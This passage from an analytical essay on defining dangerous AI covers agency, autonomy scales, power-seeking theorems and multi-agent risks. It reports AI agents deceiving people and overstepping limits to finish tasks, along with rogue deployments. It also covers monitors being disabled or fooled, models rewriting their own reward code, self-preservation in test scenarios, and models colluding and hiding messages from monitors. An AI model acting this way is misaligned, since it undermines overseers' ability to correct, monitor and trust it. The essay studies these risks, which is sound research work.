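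The profile is more useful for choosing safeguards. A highly autonomous agent may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it, while one that acts in the physical world needs thorough safety checks. An agent with complex goals is harder to verify because people may be unable to judge whether it has done the job well. The profile changes when a developer adds tools or memory to the same model, or releases it to hundreds of millions of users. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore see a case for regularly reassessing each deployment.

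The Google DeepMind team that divided AGI into levels also made a separate scale for autonomy, based on how people use AI: not at all, or as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert or agent. A consultant does substantial work but only when a person asks, whereas an agent is fully autonomous. More capable AI makes the higher levels possible, but people can still choose a lower one. The team associated the tool level with risks such as the loss of human skills, and the agent level with risks such as misaligned goals and the concentration of power.

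### Better than the best human groups

An AI system that tried to take control would face governments, armies and companies, so the best individual human may be the wrong comparison. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a forum post, proposes watching for "strategically superhuman" agents, which outperform the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. Such agents would need the skills of outstanding chief executives, military officers and statesmen, including predicting what people and organisations will do, building coalitions, and gathering resources over several years while adjusting the plan.

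Like the strategist, an agent with these skills could pay or persuade people to do what it cannot do itself. The post claims that AI agents will not pose existential risks before they reach human-level strategic ability, but probably will soon afterwards.

A threshold based on comparing AI agents with human groups can move. One commenter points out that people who use AI become better strategists, so AI agents might grow extremely powerful without ever overtaking them. The post's author accepts that humanity could stay ahead this way but does not count on it, because AI agents could adopt many of the same improvements, though not brain implants.

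Another commenter doubts that superior strategy would be decisive without resources, since a clever agent on a laptop with little money could not do much. The author replies that such an agent would not be strategically superhuman, because the definition concerns what an agent can do in its situation. This answers the objection but makes the concept harder to use in advance. To find out whether a model was strategically superhuman, a developer would need to test its skill at strategy and also know what money, computers and contacts it would have.

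### Where three of the cases fall

The table gives approximate placements for the first three imaginary cases, whose descriptions leave out some of the details these schemes need.

| | A: biological design model | B: imitator | C: strategist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three conditions | Advanced capability only | Probably planning and awareness, but no capability above the best humans | All three |
| Property X | None or low | Unclear | High |
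| Strategically superhuman | No | No | Yes, with enough resources |
| Four-scale profile | Possibly high efficacy, low on the rest | High generality, with autonomy and efficacy depending on use | High goal complexity, with autonomy and efficacy depending on use |
| Autonomy level | Tool or consultant | Up to agent | Up to agent |

Agency-based concepts deal with the strategist better than AGI or a list of dangerous capabilities does, because they are based on the properties that it has, planning and an understanding of power.

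The imitator meets two of Carlsmith's three conditions. Carlsmith counts a system as planning, whatever its mechanism, if treating it as a planner predicts its behaviour. A faithful copy of a skilled project manager would pass this test, and it would understand being switched off as well as a person does. It fails the remaining condition because it never outperforms the best humans. However, Carlsmith also allows one system to consist of many smaller ones, so a large organisation of imitators might meet all three.

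### Means, motive and opportunity

In its first Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March 2026, the evaluation organisation METR examined whether AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them.

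METR found that the agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

On motive, it found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. It reported no known cases, outside artificial scenarios, of agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power.

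A model's opportunity to misbehave depended on the companies' monitoring, which caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors could not read the researcher's private notes, which would have exposed the attempt almost immediately. The most advanced models would have had more trouble, because they reasoned through hard tasks in ordinary language that a monitor could read.

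METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. These findings predate GPT-6 Astra, so they are not a reliable guide to what agents could do by the end of 2026.

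METR found that the agents broke rules to finish a task, whereas Carlsmith's argument concerns agents that seek lasting power. But an agent that wanted more computing power to finish a task might start unauthorised copies of itself without any long-term plan. An inspector who looked only for ambitious goals could miss that.

This approach also has a better scope than a test of one model. METR judged each company's agents together with their permissions and monitors. It considers periodic assessments of a company much more promising than the usual practice of examining a model when it goes on sale. A company may use its strongest models internally long before then. But outsiders can make these assessments only with the company's cooperation and only once the agents are running.

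### How strong the evidence is

"Loss of control" covers outcomes of very different severity. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish three degrees. A deviation causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. They leave out human disempowerment, the outcome in Carlsmith's argument, because of its uncertain nature.

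Loss of control can also be passive or active. In passive loss of control, people hand over decisions until they can no longer oversee them effectively, as in the economy of Case E. In active loss of control, AI systems evade or oppose human oversight. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) covers only active loss of control that nobody intended and that involves power-seeking. It identifies eight properties that could contribute to this kind of loss and reviews 19 studies, some covering several properties.

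Three of the reviewers independently judged whether each study measured the right thing, covered all of it, and applied outside the experiment. In their verdicts, "plausible" and "implausible" describe the direction and quality of the evidence, not a probability.

| Property | Assessments | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (making and maintaining copies of itself) | 2 | Speculative |
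| Goal misgeneralisation (learning a wrong goal that worked in training) | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how its work is scored) | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and what situation it is in) | 6 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible |

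The verdict on replication is "speculative" because the two studies disagreed. The evidence on deception is the broadest, but most of those experiments used prompts that strongly steered the models. One study of self-preservation tested 16 models in invented crises, and in many of them a model could protect its goal only through harmful action. In a study of reward hacking, models trained on tasks that were easy to cheat on sometimes rewrote the code that calculated their own rewards, which nobody had trained them to do. This happened in less than 1% of cases, but further training did not eliminate it.

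The verdict on situational awareness is the most disputed. The best-designed study found that models failed its tests, and the studies with positive results could not rule out that models had memorised well-known tests. But Uuk and colleagues found that more generous scoring could reverse this negative verdict. Bengio and colleagues reported that some newer models can tell when they are being tested, which also counts against it.

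Uuk and colleagues call loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, but they do not turn the eight verdicts into an estimate because nobody knows how the properties combine. The review covers only models available up to mid-2025, which are far behind the best models of late 2026. The reviewers also chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking demonstrations over experiments that found nothing.

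Better evidence may be hard to obtain. The most convincing way to test whether a model would escape and copy itself across the internet is to give it a real chance to do so, which no responsible laboratory would allow. Agency is therefore harder to check in advance than hacking skill, which testers can measure on a simulated network. The evidence could remain weak even if the danger became serious, which is a good reason not to treat "weakly plausible" as reassurance.

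Given this uncertainty, Stix and colleagues favour limiting a system's tools and permissions, as Luuk does, and also checking whether it operates in a critical setting, such as a power grid. These precautions do not require knowing the system's goals. They would also help against ordinary malfunctions, which could cause a loss of control even if every system had the goals its makers intended.

### When a person supplies the planning

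A person can supply the planning and strategic awareness that an AI system lacks, just as a user can supply the laboratory for a biological attack. An intelligence agency might have a system that was superhuman at hacking and manipulation but had no aims of its own. The agency's officers could choose the targets, decide when to hide, and use each success to gain more power. People also did all the strategic planning for Stuxnet, the malicious software that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges and had no agency. If AI becomes superhuman at hacking and manipulation before it becomes good at long-term strategy, this danger will arrive before the one Carlsmith describes.

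If a small group used AI to take permanent control from everyone else, that could also be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would lose control over its future even though some humans were still in charge.

One reply is that the officers and the AI system together meet all three conditions. They do, but this assesses the partnership instead of the system, and an inspector who examined only the system would find no agency. A better reply is that the officers are misusing the system, which calls for different safeguards. Carlsmith deliberately examines one worry and acknowledges that AI could cause an existential catastrophe in other ways.

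Misuse and AI agents with their own goals require different safeguards. A developer can limit misuse by restricting access, and police can trace messages and money between conspirators. Conspirators can also direct only so many AI systems at once. None of this would do much against an agent pursuing its own goals inside the company that built it. The company would need ways to give the agent the right goals, monitor it and shut it down. Those measures would do little to stop a dictator, who would want a system that always obeyed.

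This reply justifies studying the two dangers separately, but it also means that agency cannot be the only criterion for identifying dangerous AI. Checks for planning and strategic awareness would not flag the biological design model, even though someone could use it to cause harm.

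## Power as the measure of danger

An AI system with no goals of its own can still give somebody a great deal of power, which is a reason to judge systems by power instead of by intelligence or agency. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2022) argues in *Trust and Cooperation* that the threat comes from "super-power", not "super-intelligence". On this view, intelligence matters mainly as one way of getting power. A system can also get power because its owners connect it to a bank or a missile force, while a brilliant system that nobody listens to has almost none. But "power" has several meanings, and some writers on AI switch between them within the same argument.

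### Power to and power over

Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates two of these meanings: power-to, the capacity to do a broad range of things, and power-over, the ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise do. When a researcher cures cancer, the researcher gains power-to from the wealth the cure brings, and the patients gain it from being healthy again. Power-over always affects somebody else, though not always for the worse. A good basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. Bales uses "domination" only for illegitimate power over others.

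The distinction between domination and power-to undermines a simple argument for expecting disaster: AI systems will gain power, one party's gain in power is always another's loss, and so people will lose power. The second step is true only of domination, and the usual arguments predict that AI systems will seek power-to.

Power-to can still leave other people worse off, depending on how an agent gets and uses it. An agent that invents a better way to mine may leave everyone with more metal. One that steals metal, or takes the deposits that are easiest to reach, leaves less for others. An agent might also use its power in ways that make the world harder for people to live in.

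Bales describes three harms people could suffer as a result: domination; incapacitation, in which people lose the ability to build a good life, with food, shelter and friends; and disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation. Disenfranchisement does not require incapacitation, since people could be comfortable and well fed but have no say in where their society was going. Permanent disenfranchisement would come closest of the three to the existential standard.

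Whether AI systems would disenfranchise people depends partly on the scope of their goals. Control of civilisation might be useful to a system whose goal is to get as much money as possible, with no deadline or limit, but not to one that has to give advice on one stock trade within the next minute. Bales considers it an open empirical question whether AI systems will develop such broad goals.

He also points out that only a system within a certain range of ability would have reason to control people. A weaker system would be unable to, while one far stronger than people would not need their labour or fear their resistance. Even a system within that range might prefer trade to force, since people would fight back with whatever AI systems they still controlled. This is only partly reassuring, because a system that had no use for people would also have less reason to avoid harming them. Bales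 concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI systems, and he considers the case for expecting such systems speculative.

### Having power without seeking it

A system can have power it never sought. Software that runs a national electricity grid can turn off the lights in a million homes, whether or not it has any goals. Some philosophers hold that the ability to control people illegitimately is domination, even if nobody uses it. A weak agent might also seek power without having any, for example if it tries to copy itself onto other computers and fails every time.

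The difference between having power and seeking it matters when inspectors check a system in advance. They can learn much of what a system has power over from its permissions, connections and users. Finding out whether it seeks power is much harder, because they have to know its goals. A concept based on having power therefore avoids the worst measurement problem that agency raises, but it also covers the grid software and every other reliable program in a responsible position. Anyone who wants a narrower concept needs a reason to think that some systems will seek more power than people give them.

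### The claim that many goals lead to power

The usual reason is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful. In a well-known 2012 statement of the claim, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that certain means would help an agent "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Survival is the standard example, because a destroyed agent cannot make paperclips or cure diseases. Other examples are money, information, and keeping one's present goals, since an agent whose goals change will stop working towards the old ones.

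The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds two claims in Bostrom's statement and adds a third that warnings about takeover need:

- **Goal Realization:** certain means would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those means.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power in an existential catastrophe.

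Each claim is stronger than the one before it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Most people want some money or power, few would do serious harm to get more, and almost nobody tries to rule the world.

### A formula for power

Alexander Turner and colleagues gave instrumental convergence a mathematical form in 2021. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, presents their definition, which is usually written in capitals to distinguish it from the ordinary word:

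$$\text{POWER}_c(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R\sim c}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here s is the agent's state, such as its position in a maze. The reward function R represents a possible goal by giving every state a number for how good it is. Nobody knows which goal the agent will have, so c is a probability distribution over reward functions. V* is the total future reward the agent would collect from s if it always acted optimally for R. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and an agent with a γ close to 1 is far-sighted.

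The formula subtracts R(s) to exclude the reward for the agent's current state. The symbol 𝔼 means an average over all the possible goals, and the fraction at the front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. POWER is therefore roughly how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over the goals it might have.

A small example shows how having more options increases an agent's POWER. Suppose that each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, and that the agent moves once and then stays where it is forever. With one available destination, the agent's POWER is 1/2, the average of one random number. With two, it can choose the better one, and its POWER is 2/3. With nine, its POWER is 9/10. An agent that has been permanently shut down can only remain shut down, so its POWER is also 1/2.

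Turner and colleagues proved two general results. The first is that, for "most" goals, a state with more options has at least as much POWER as one with fewer. Here "most" means that, across all possible arrangements of any given set of rewards among the states, at least as many favour the state with more options as favour the other. The second is that, under certain conditions, an action that keeps more options open is also best for most goals, in the same sense. Shutdown leaves an agent with only one option, so most arrangements favour avoiding it.

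The theorems are not about people, and the claim that keeping options open leads to harming people is a conjecture. Turner and colleagues suggested, but did not prove, that the best strategies for far-sighted agents would tend to involve gathering resources at the expense of other agents.

### What the theorems leave unproved

Thorstad argues that this step needs more support than it has. An agent with high POWER is in a good position to achieve its goals, whatever they are, and they might include saving the whales or benefiting humanity. An agent that considered shutdown the best outcome could even seek power in this sense by shutting itself down. The theorems may support the claim that an agent that already wants to take over would resist being switched off, but they do not show that many agents would want to take over.

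He also objects to counting arrangements of rewards. A man who meets an old woman at a road crossing could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most ways of assigning values to these options would lead him to commit a crime, and adding more crimes to the list would increase the proportion. But a longer list does not make him more likely to harm her. Likewise, the number of possible goals that would favour a takeover does not show how often training will produce such a goal.

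This objection seems right that the theorems cannot show that training will go wrong, but it cannot show that training will go well either. A count of all possible goals gives little reason to worry to someone who thinks developers can choose an agent's goals fairly accurately, and more reason to someone who thinks training often gives agents goals that nobody chose.

An older theorem has a similar gap. In 2015, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares described a universe divided into regions, where an agent moves resources to the regions it cares about most. If the agent does not care about the region where people live, it will strip that region of resources whenever it gains by doing so. Thorstad accepts this but points out that the designers would presumably set how much the agent cares about each region. If they gave the human region a high value, then by the same mathematics the agent would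 move resources into it.

He also objects that a technical trick might remove the threat. Developers could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. Dreamland contains more options than the rest of the agent's world, so by the theorem's logic most agents would choose to go there. If a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much the same, then the number of states is not a good guide to its behaviour. This is a serious problem for the counting argument, although it does not show that Dreamland would work on a real agent.

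Thorstad's last main objection concerns moral understanding. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that was told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gave tumours to every living person to run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was far from the best available, whether it would do this. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He infers that systems which understand language are much less likely than simple ones to take an instruction to a monstrous extreme.

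The answer is evidence that the model understood the moral problem, but it is weaker evidence of what an agent would do if it could not finish a task without breaking a rule. The agents that METR examined often broke rules in that situation, but they did so to finish tasks, not to gain lasting power, so METR's findings do not support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit either.

### No complete scale of power

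In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the claim that Thorstad criticises. Like Turner and colleagues, he imagines an agent whose goals are random and not biased towards any outcome, but he makes fewer assumptions about its situation. He counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes.

Suppose such an agent can choose between two positions, one of which offers everything the other does and more. Tarsney proves that the agent is more likely than not to choose the one that offers more. If that position expands the agent's options in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent will almost certainly choose it. Survival fits this pattern because an agent that survives can usually still do nothing, which produces the same outcome as its death would have.

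Real choices are rarely so clear, since nearly every action closes off some possibilities. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible positions by power could reliably predict what agents with unknown goals would choose. With four possible outcomes, his proof compares two positions. In one, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each.

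An agent that likes three of the outcomes and hates the fourth does better in the first position, where it can guarantee a good result, than in the second, where its chance of one is 5/6. An agent that likes only one outcome does better in the second position, where its chance is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Neither position is more powerful for both agents, so an inspector who wants to rank AI systems by power has to know or assume something about what those systems want.

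Tarsney makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Almost any agent would find this attractive, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Instrumental convergence is therefore most informative about an agent that has a good chance of dominating everyone else. It is much less informative about an agent in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful individuals face many rivals, and where seeking power is risky and rules out pleasant alternatives such as a quiet life.

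*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* points out that people could permanently lose power to many competing AI systems as well as to one, though a world with many systems would probably have better ways to detect and resist misbehaving AI. A concept of dangerous AI should therefore apply to both situations, but the mathematics described so far is weakest where there are several agents.

### POWER when others are acting too

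Jacob Stavrianos, whom Turner mentored, extended the definition to games in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021). Each player receives a goal at random and chooses a strategy. A player's POWER is the best result it could expect given the other players' strategies, averaged over the goals it might have.

He applied this to constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same constant. Chess is one if a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, with a draw counted as a win for black. When two beginners play, either could win by exploiting the other's mistakes, so each has a POWER of 1 and the total is 2. If both played perfectly, the same side would always win, and the total would be 0. Stavrianos proved that the total POWER is never below the constant and reaches it only when no player could do better by changing strategy alone. Power becomes scarcer as the players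 improve, because they make fewer mistakes for each other to exploit.

The proof covers only players with completely opposed goals. When players share the same goal, power need not be scarce. *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility* proposes that how scarce it is depends on how closely the players' goals agree. In an extreme example from Tarsney, everyone in a group ordering pizza will accept whatever toppings anyone else suggests, so each of them has absolute power over the order.

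Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) tested what happens between these extremes in a series of experiments that includes *Instrumental convergence*. They simulated a human and an AI system moving around a grid of nine squares. The human first learned the best strategy for its goal without the AI present. The AI then learned its own best strategy while the human's stayed fixed.

When the human and the AI had identical goals, the human had the most POWER if both were in the centre, where each had the most moves available. When their goals were unrelated, the human had the most POWER if the human was in the centre and the AI was stuck in a corner. The two therefore came into conflict over positions even though neither wanted the other to fail. The human in these experiments never learned from what the AI did. That simplification may suit a future in which AI learns far faster than people, but it leaves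 out governments and companies that change their defences after an attack.

When others can respond, having more options may not mean having more influence. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window gives up the option of swerving, but this gives the other driver a strong reason to swerve. The first driver has gained power, although a count of options would show a loss.

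### Power-intelligence

*Defining dangerous AI* criticises the typical concept of AGI for not accounting for how complex multi-agent environments could affect an agent's abilities and strategies. It proposes instead a formal measure called power-intelligence, which assesses an agent's capacity to exert influence over a class of similar multi-agent environments, called a "resemblance class".

A class of environments might, for example, consist of many auctions that differ in the number of bidders and in how cautious the bidders are. Results from a whole class are more informative than a single win, which could depend on luck or an unusual opponent. A class is also much smaller than the set of all environments a computer could simulate, so an inspector can choose environments relevant to the harm in question.

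Defenders of AGI can point out that most definitions already cover social skills, since persuasion and negotiation are cognitive tasks that people can do. But a test that shows a system negotiates as well as a professional may not show what happens when the other side learns its methods. A system that exploits its partners may do very well at first but end up with nobody willing to deal with it. Kuipers makes the related point that strategies based on over-simplified models can destroy the trust that later cooperation needs.

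An invented example, not taken from *Defining dangerous AI*, shows how the choice of measure can change how agents rank. Suppose an agent's influence is how far it can shift the probability of some outcome, such as a law passing. (*Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT* develops a more general measure of one player's effect on an outcome.) Two agents, X and Y, try to shift the probability in four settings. Each acts alone in one setting and faces rivals who adapt to its actions in the other three.

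| | Alone | Rivals 1 | Rivals 2 | Rivals 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| Agent Y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

X would rank first if each agent were tested alone, but Y ranks first on the average over the four settings. X might have one excellent plan that rivals soon learn to block, while Y might have a mediocre plan that it keeps revising. A government that expected the agents to meet opposition would have more reason to worry about Y.

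### Who chooses the settings?

The result depends on the choice of settings. If three of the four had been solitary, X would have averaged 0.65 and ranked first again. X ranks first whenever the solitary setting gets more than half of the weight. A developer that wanted a low score for its product could therefore choose a class of environments in which the product did badly and defend the choice as reasonable.

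Outsiders could reduce this problem by choosing the class of environments before the test and weighting each environment by how likely the system is to encounter it after release. They would still have to decide which environments resemble each other. A price negotiation and a hostage negotiation have much in common, but skill at one might be of little use in the other.

An average can also hide the most important setting. An agent with complete influence in one setting out of ten and none in the others averages 0.1. It would rank below an agent with an influence of 0.2 in all ten, even if its one setting were the control of nuclear weapons. A total score for AGI has the same weakness, and the remedy in both cases is to report the separate results, such as the influence in each setting.

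### Measuring influence before release

A developer can measure a system's influence in a simulation before releasing it, but only if the simulated rivals behave like real ones. Developers often train agents against copies of themselves. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, warn that the agents a system meets after training may behave very differently from those copies. Only special cases, such as some two-player games with completely opposed goals, come with a simple guarantee that the system will perform well against new opponents.

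Existing safety tests mostly resemble the solitary column of the table. In the Zero Energy tests, for example, no staff were defending the network, so the models could have much less influence against alert defenders than they had in the tests. In a blog post on teams of AI agents, Anthropic (2026) notes that the vast majority of AI safety research has studied single agents.

Testers could pit the system against human experts, which would be slow and expensive but feasible for hacking or negotiation. Influence over a whole society is harder to test, because nobody can rehearse an election or an international crisis with realistic stakes, and releasing the system would change how people behaved. They might learn to distrust its arguments, or come to rely on it and follow its advice more. Testers can therefore check power-intelligence in advance fairly well when the contest is small and repeatable,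 but poorly when the consequences would be greatest.

### Is it just general intelligence with company?

Legg and Hutter's sum for universal intelligence already includes social environments, such as those with simulated rivals who learn, though it gives them very little weight. Restricting the sum to a chosen class of social environments, and weighting them by importance instead of simplicity, would give something close to power-intelligence.

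Another difference is that reward doesn't require influence. In an environment that rewards correct forecasts, a program that predicts the weather perfectly could earn the full reward, and so score well there on Legg and Hutter's measure, without having any influence on the weather. Influence matters more for identifying danger. The difference narrows if every environment gives a reward only for changing something, so power-intelligence may be better described as a specialised relative of general intelligence than as its opposite.

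Real rivals can also respond to what they know about an agent before it acts. A bank might study a released model and prepare for the methods of fraud it uses most. In Legg and Hutter's formula, an environment responds only to what the agent does, so the formula leaves out this kind of preparation. A measure meant for the real world would need to include it.

### How the cases compare

Power-intelligence identifies the strategist of Case C more directly than any concept considered so far, because the strategist keeps its influence when rivals adapt. A single imitator would have about as much influence as the skilled person it imitates, which could be very little or, for a gifted politician, a great deal. A million copies might have far more, so the rating would depend on whether an inspector counted them together.

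The biological design model is hard to assess by this measure, as it was by agency. It only answers requests, so it has little influence of its own over other agents, but it could greatly increase the influence of a user who wanted to start a pandemic. An inspector could compare what the user can bring about with and without the model, but would then be assessing the user and the model together. The thousand agents and the economy of services also raise the question of whether to assess the members or the whole, since each member might have little influence even if the whole had a great deal.

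Even a perfect measurement of influence would not distinguish a system that threatens people from one that protects them. A strategist that wanted to start a war could get the same score as one that wanted to prevent it. *Defining dangerous AI* therefore considers both an agent's power-intelligence and whether its relations with others might give it an incentive to harm them.

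## Competition, dependence and complementarity between agents

*Defining dangerous AI* treats an AI system as dangerous when it both has high power-intelligence, so it can influence others across a class of similar multi-agent environments, and has relations with other agents that might give it an incentive to harm them. A program that would profit from swindling people doesn't meet this definition if it never fools anyone, because it lacks influence. A superb negotiator may have influence but no incentive to do harm if it does well only when its clients prosper.

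Neither condition mentions how many kinds of task a system can do, which is the main difference between the paper's concept and AGI. The paper also presents this concept as more informative about existential risk than "power-seeking" intelligence. An agent may seek power without hurting anyone, or have a reason to hurt others without wanting more power.

An incentive may also never lead to harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that an explanation of harm has to show how a system uses its influence and why the safeguards fail. An explanation of existential harm must also show how the consequences lead to a permanent outcome. The 2025 definition requires only that relations "might" create an incentive, so it is more useful for choosing which systems to watch than for predicting what they will do.

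### Three relations

The paper examines relations such as competition, dependence and complementarity. In the ordinary sense, two agents compete when one's success leaves less for the other, as when two companies bid for the same power station. One agent depends on another when it needs something the other supplies, as a data centre needs technicians. Agents are complementary when they achieve more together than they could separately, like a surgeon and an anaesthetist.

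Competition can give even an unambitious agent a reason to seek power. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), an agent that wants only to survive may need power for protection if others might attack it and it cannot rely on anyone to retaliate against them. Competition can also put agents that avoid causing harm at a disadvantage. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* gives the example of a company that would prefer to sell a less dangerous pesticide but would lose its customers to a competitor selling a cheaper, more dangerous one. With advanced AI, companies might face pressure to find pesticides whose harms are harder to trace to them.

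An AI agent that depends on people has a reason to keep them alive and willing to work, whereas people who depend on AI agents find it hard to refuse them anything. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* warns of an existential risk if society came to depend on a system of agents whose new goals displaced human wellbeing. Competition may favour agents with certain goals, so the goals of the whole population could shift even if no individual agent changed its goals.

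Complementarity protects only those who take part in it, even though it looks like the safest of these relations. A planning agent and a hacking agent that work well together threaten everyone else more than either would alone.

### How an incentive can reverse

An AI agent's dependence on people can change whether it benefits from harming them. Suppose, in an invented example that is not from *Defining dangerous AI*, that leaving people alone is worth 3 to an agent, in whatever units measure its success. Harming them would bring it 5, perhaps because it would get the land and electricity they use. But it would also lose the work of the technicians and chip makers it needs, which is worth 4 to it. Harming people would therefore yield only 1, so the agent does better by leaving them alone.

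Now suppose that robots learn to do the same work. The agent no longer loses anything when the technicians stop working, so harm yields the full 5. The incentive has reversed, although the agent's intelligence and goals have not changed. A test of general ability would give the same score before and after.

Let H be the gain from harm, D the value of the human inputs the agent would lose, and L the value of leaving people alone. Harm pays when:

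$$H - D > L$$

With these numbers, the robots gain more than they lose by harming people once D falls below 2. To reach that point, they need to replace only slightly more than half of the human inputs, so an inspector who waited for full automation would be too late. The last row of the table adds complementarity through joint research with people, which is worth another 3.

| Situation | Value of leaving people alone | Value of harming them |
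|---|---|---|
| The agent needs all the human inputs | 3 | 1 |
| Robots replace half of the inputs | 3 | 3 |
| Robots replace all of the inputs | 3 | 5 |
| Robots replace all of the inputs, but joint research continues | 6 | 5 |

The example assumes that the agent is indifferent to people. If it cared about their welfare, that alone would give it a reason not to harm them, and the robots might make no difference. Relations between agents matter most when an agent is indifferent to people or its goals are unknown.

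A defender of the AGI concept could fairly object that intelligence and dependence are not separate, because a sufficiently able agent could design the robots itself. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* predicts that people will become "more like pawns than players" once AI agents are better strategists, and will probably lose the resources they need to survive once machines can replace their labour. Dependence may therefore only postpone the danger, and an agent that understood this might cooperate until the robots were ready. But counting the workers a chip factory needs is easier than discovering an agent's goals, so falling dependence could be a useful warning sign.

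The strategist in Case C has the influence the definition requires, but it depends heavily on people because it cannot steer a robot across a room. It would become more dangerous if someone else built good robots that it could direct. The biological design model in Case A has no goals, so no relation with other agents can give it an incentive, although its user may have one.

### The argument from interaction

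The example supports a general argument about where danger comes from:

1. An agent that pursues goals has a reason to harm others only if harm serves those goals better than its other options.
2. Which option is best depends partly on what other agents want, what they supply and how they would respond.
3. These conditions can change while the agent's own abilities and goals stay the same.
4. Therefore, nobody can judge how dangerous an agent is from its abilities and goals alone.

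The first premise is about deliberate harm, but an agent could also damage the atmosphere by running too many power stations, without gaining anything from the damage itself. The argument still partly applies, because other agents' responses affect whether the agent gets away with it, but "incentive to harm" is a misleading description of the problem.

The second premise is plausible for any agent that others can help, hinder or punish, but it would be false for an agent so powerful that nobody's response mattered. The third premise follows from examples like the robots.

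Ability still matters. A system that can do almost nothing will remain harmless whatever its relations with other agents, and a very able one may have a reason to harm people in many more situations. But an inspector also has to know something about the system's situation. This is another reason to reassess systems after their release, because a rival's new product or a fall in the price of robots could change the incentives of a system that nobody has modified.

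### Three ways for agents to fail together

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of what can go wrong between AI agents. It leaves out any risk that could arise in much the same way from a single system. It distinguishes three kinds of failure, according to whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

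Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together. In one experiment, researchers trained one language model on American driving rules, which require drivers to move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which require them to move left. When the two had to clear a path together, they failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the same models without this training. Each model had learned a sensible rule, and testing either one among drivers who followed the same rule might not have revealed a problem.

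Conflict happens when agents with different goals end up with an outcome that some of them could improve on without making the others worse off. Wars, lawsuits and overfishing are conflicts in this sense. In a test of 15 language models that shared a lake, a pasture or a limited capacity for pollution, the best model kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. In another experiment, models controlled eight imaginary nations, and all five models tested escalated in some way, even though they could have chosen peaceful actions.

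Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, such as an agreement between sellers to keep prices high. Collusion between AI systems would also undermine safety methods in which one system checks another. Monitors may miss it. GPT-4 could pass hidden messages in ordinary-looking text undetected 26% of the time, compared with 18% for the older GPT-3.5.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating. But conflict and collusion may get worse, because more capable agents can pursue their own interests more effectively. All these experiments used models far weaker than those of late 2026, so the percentages are out of date, but this reasoning does not depend on those figures.

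Seven risk factors can lead to these failures. They overlap, and a single disaster might involve several.

| Risk factor | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others do not | Two sides that misjudge each other's strength fight when both would have preferred a deal |
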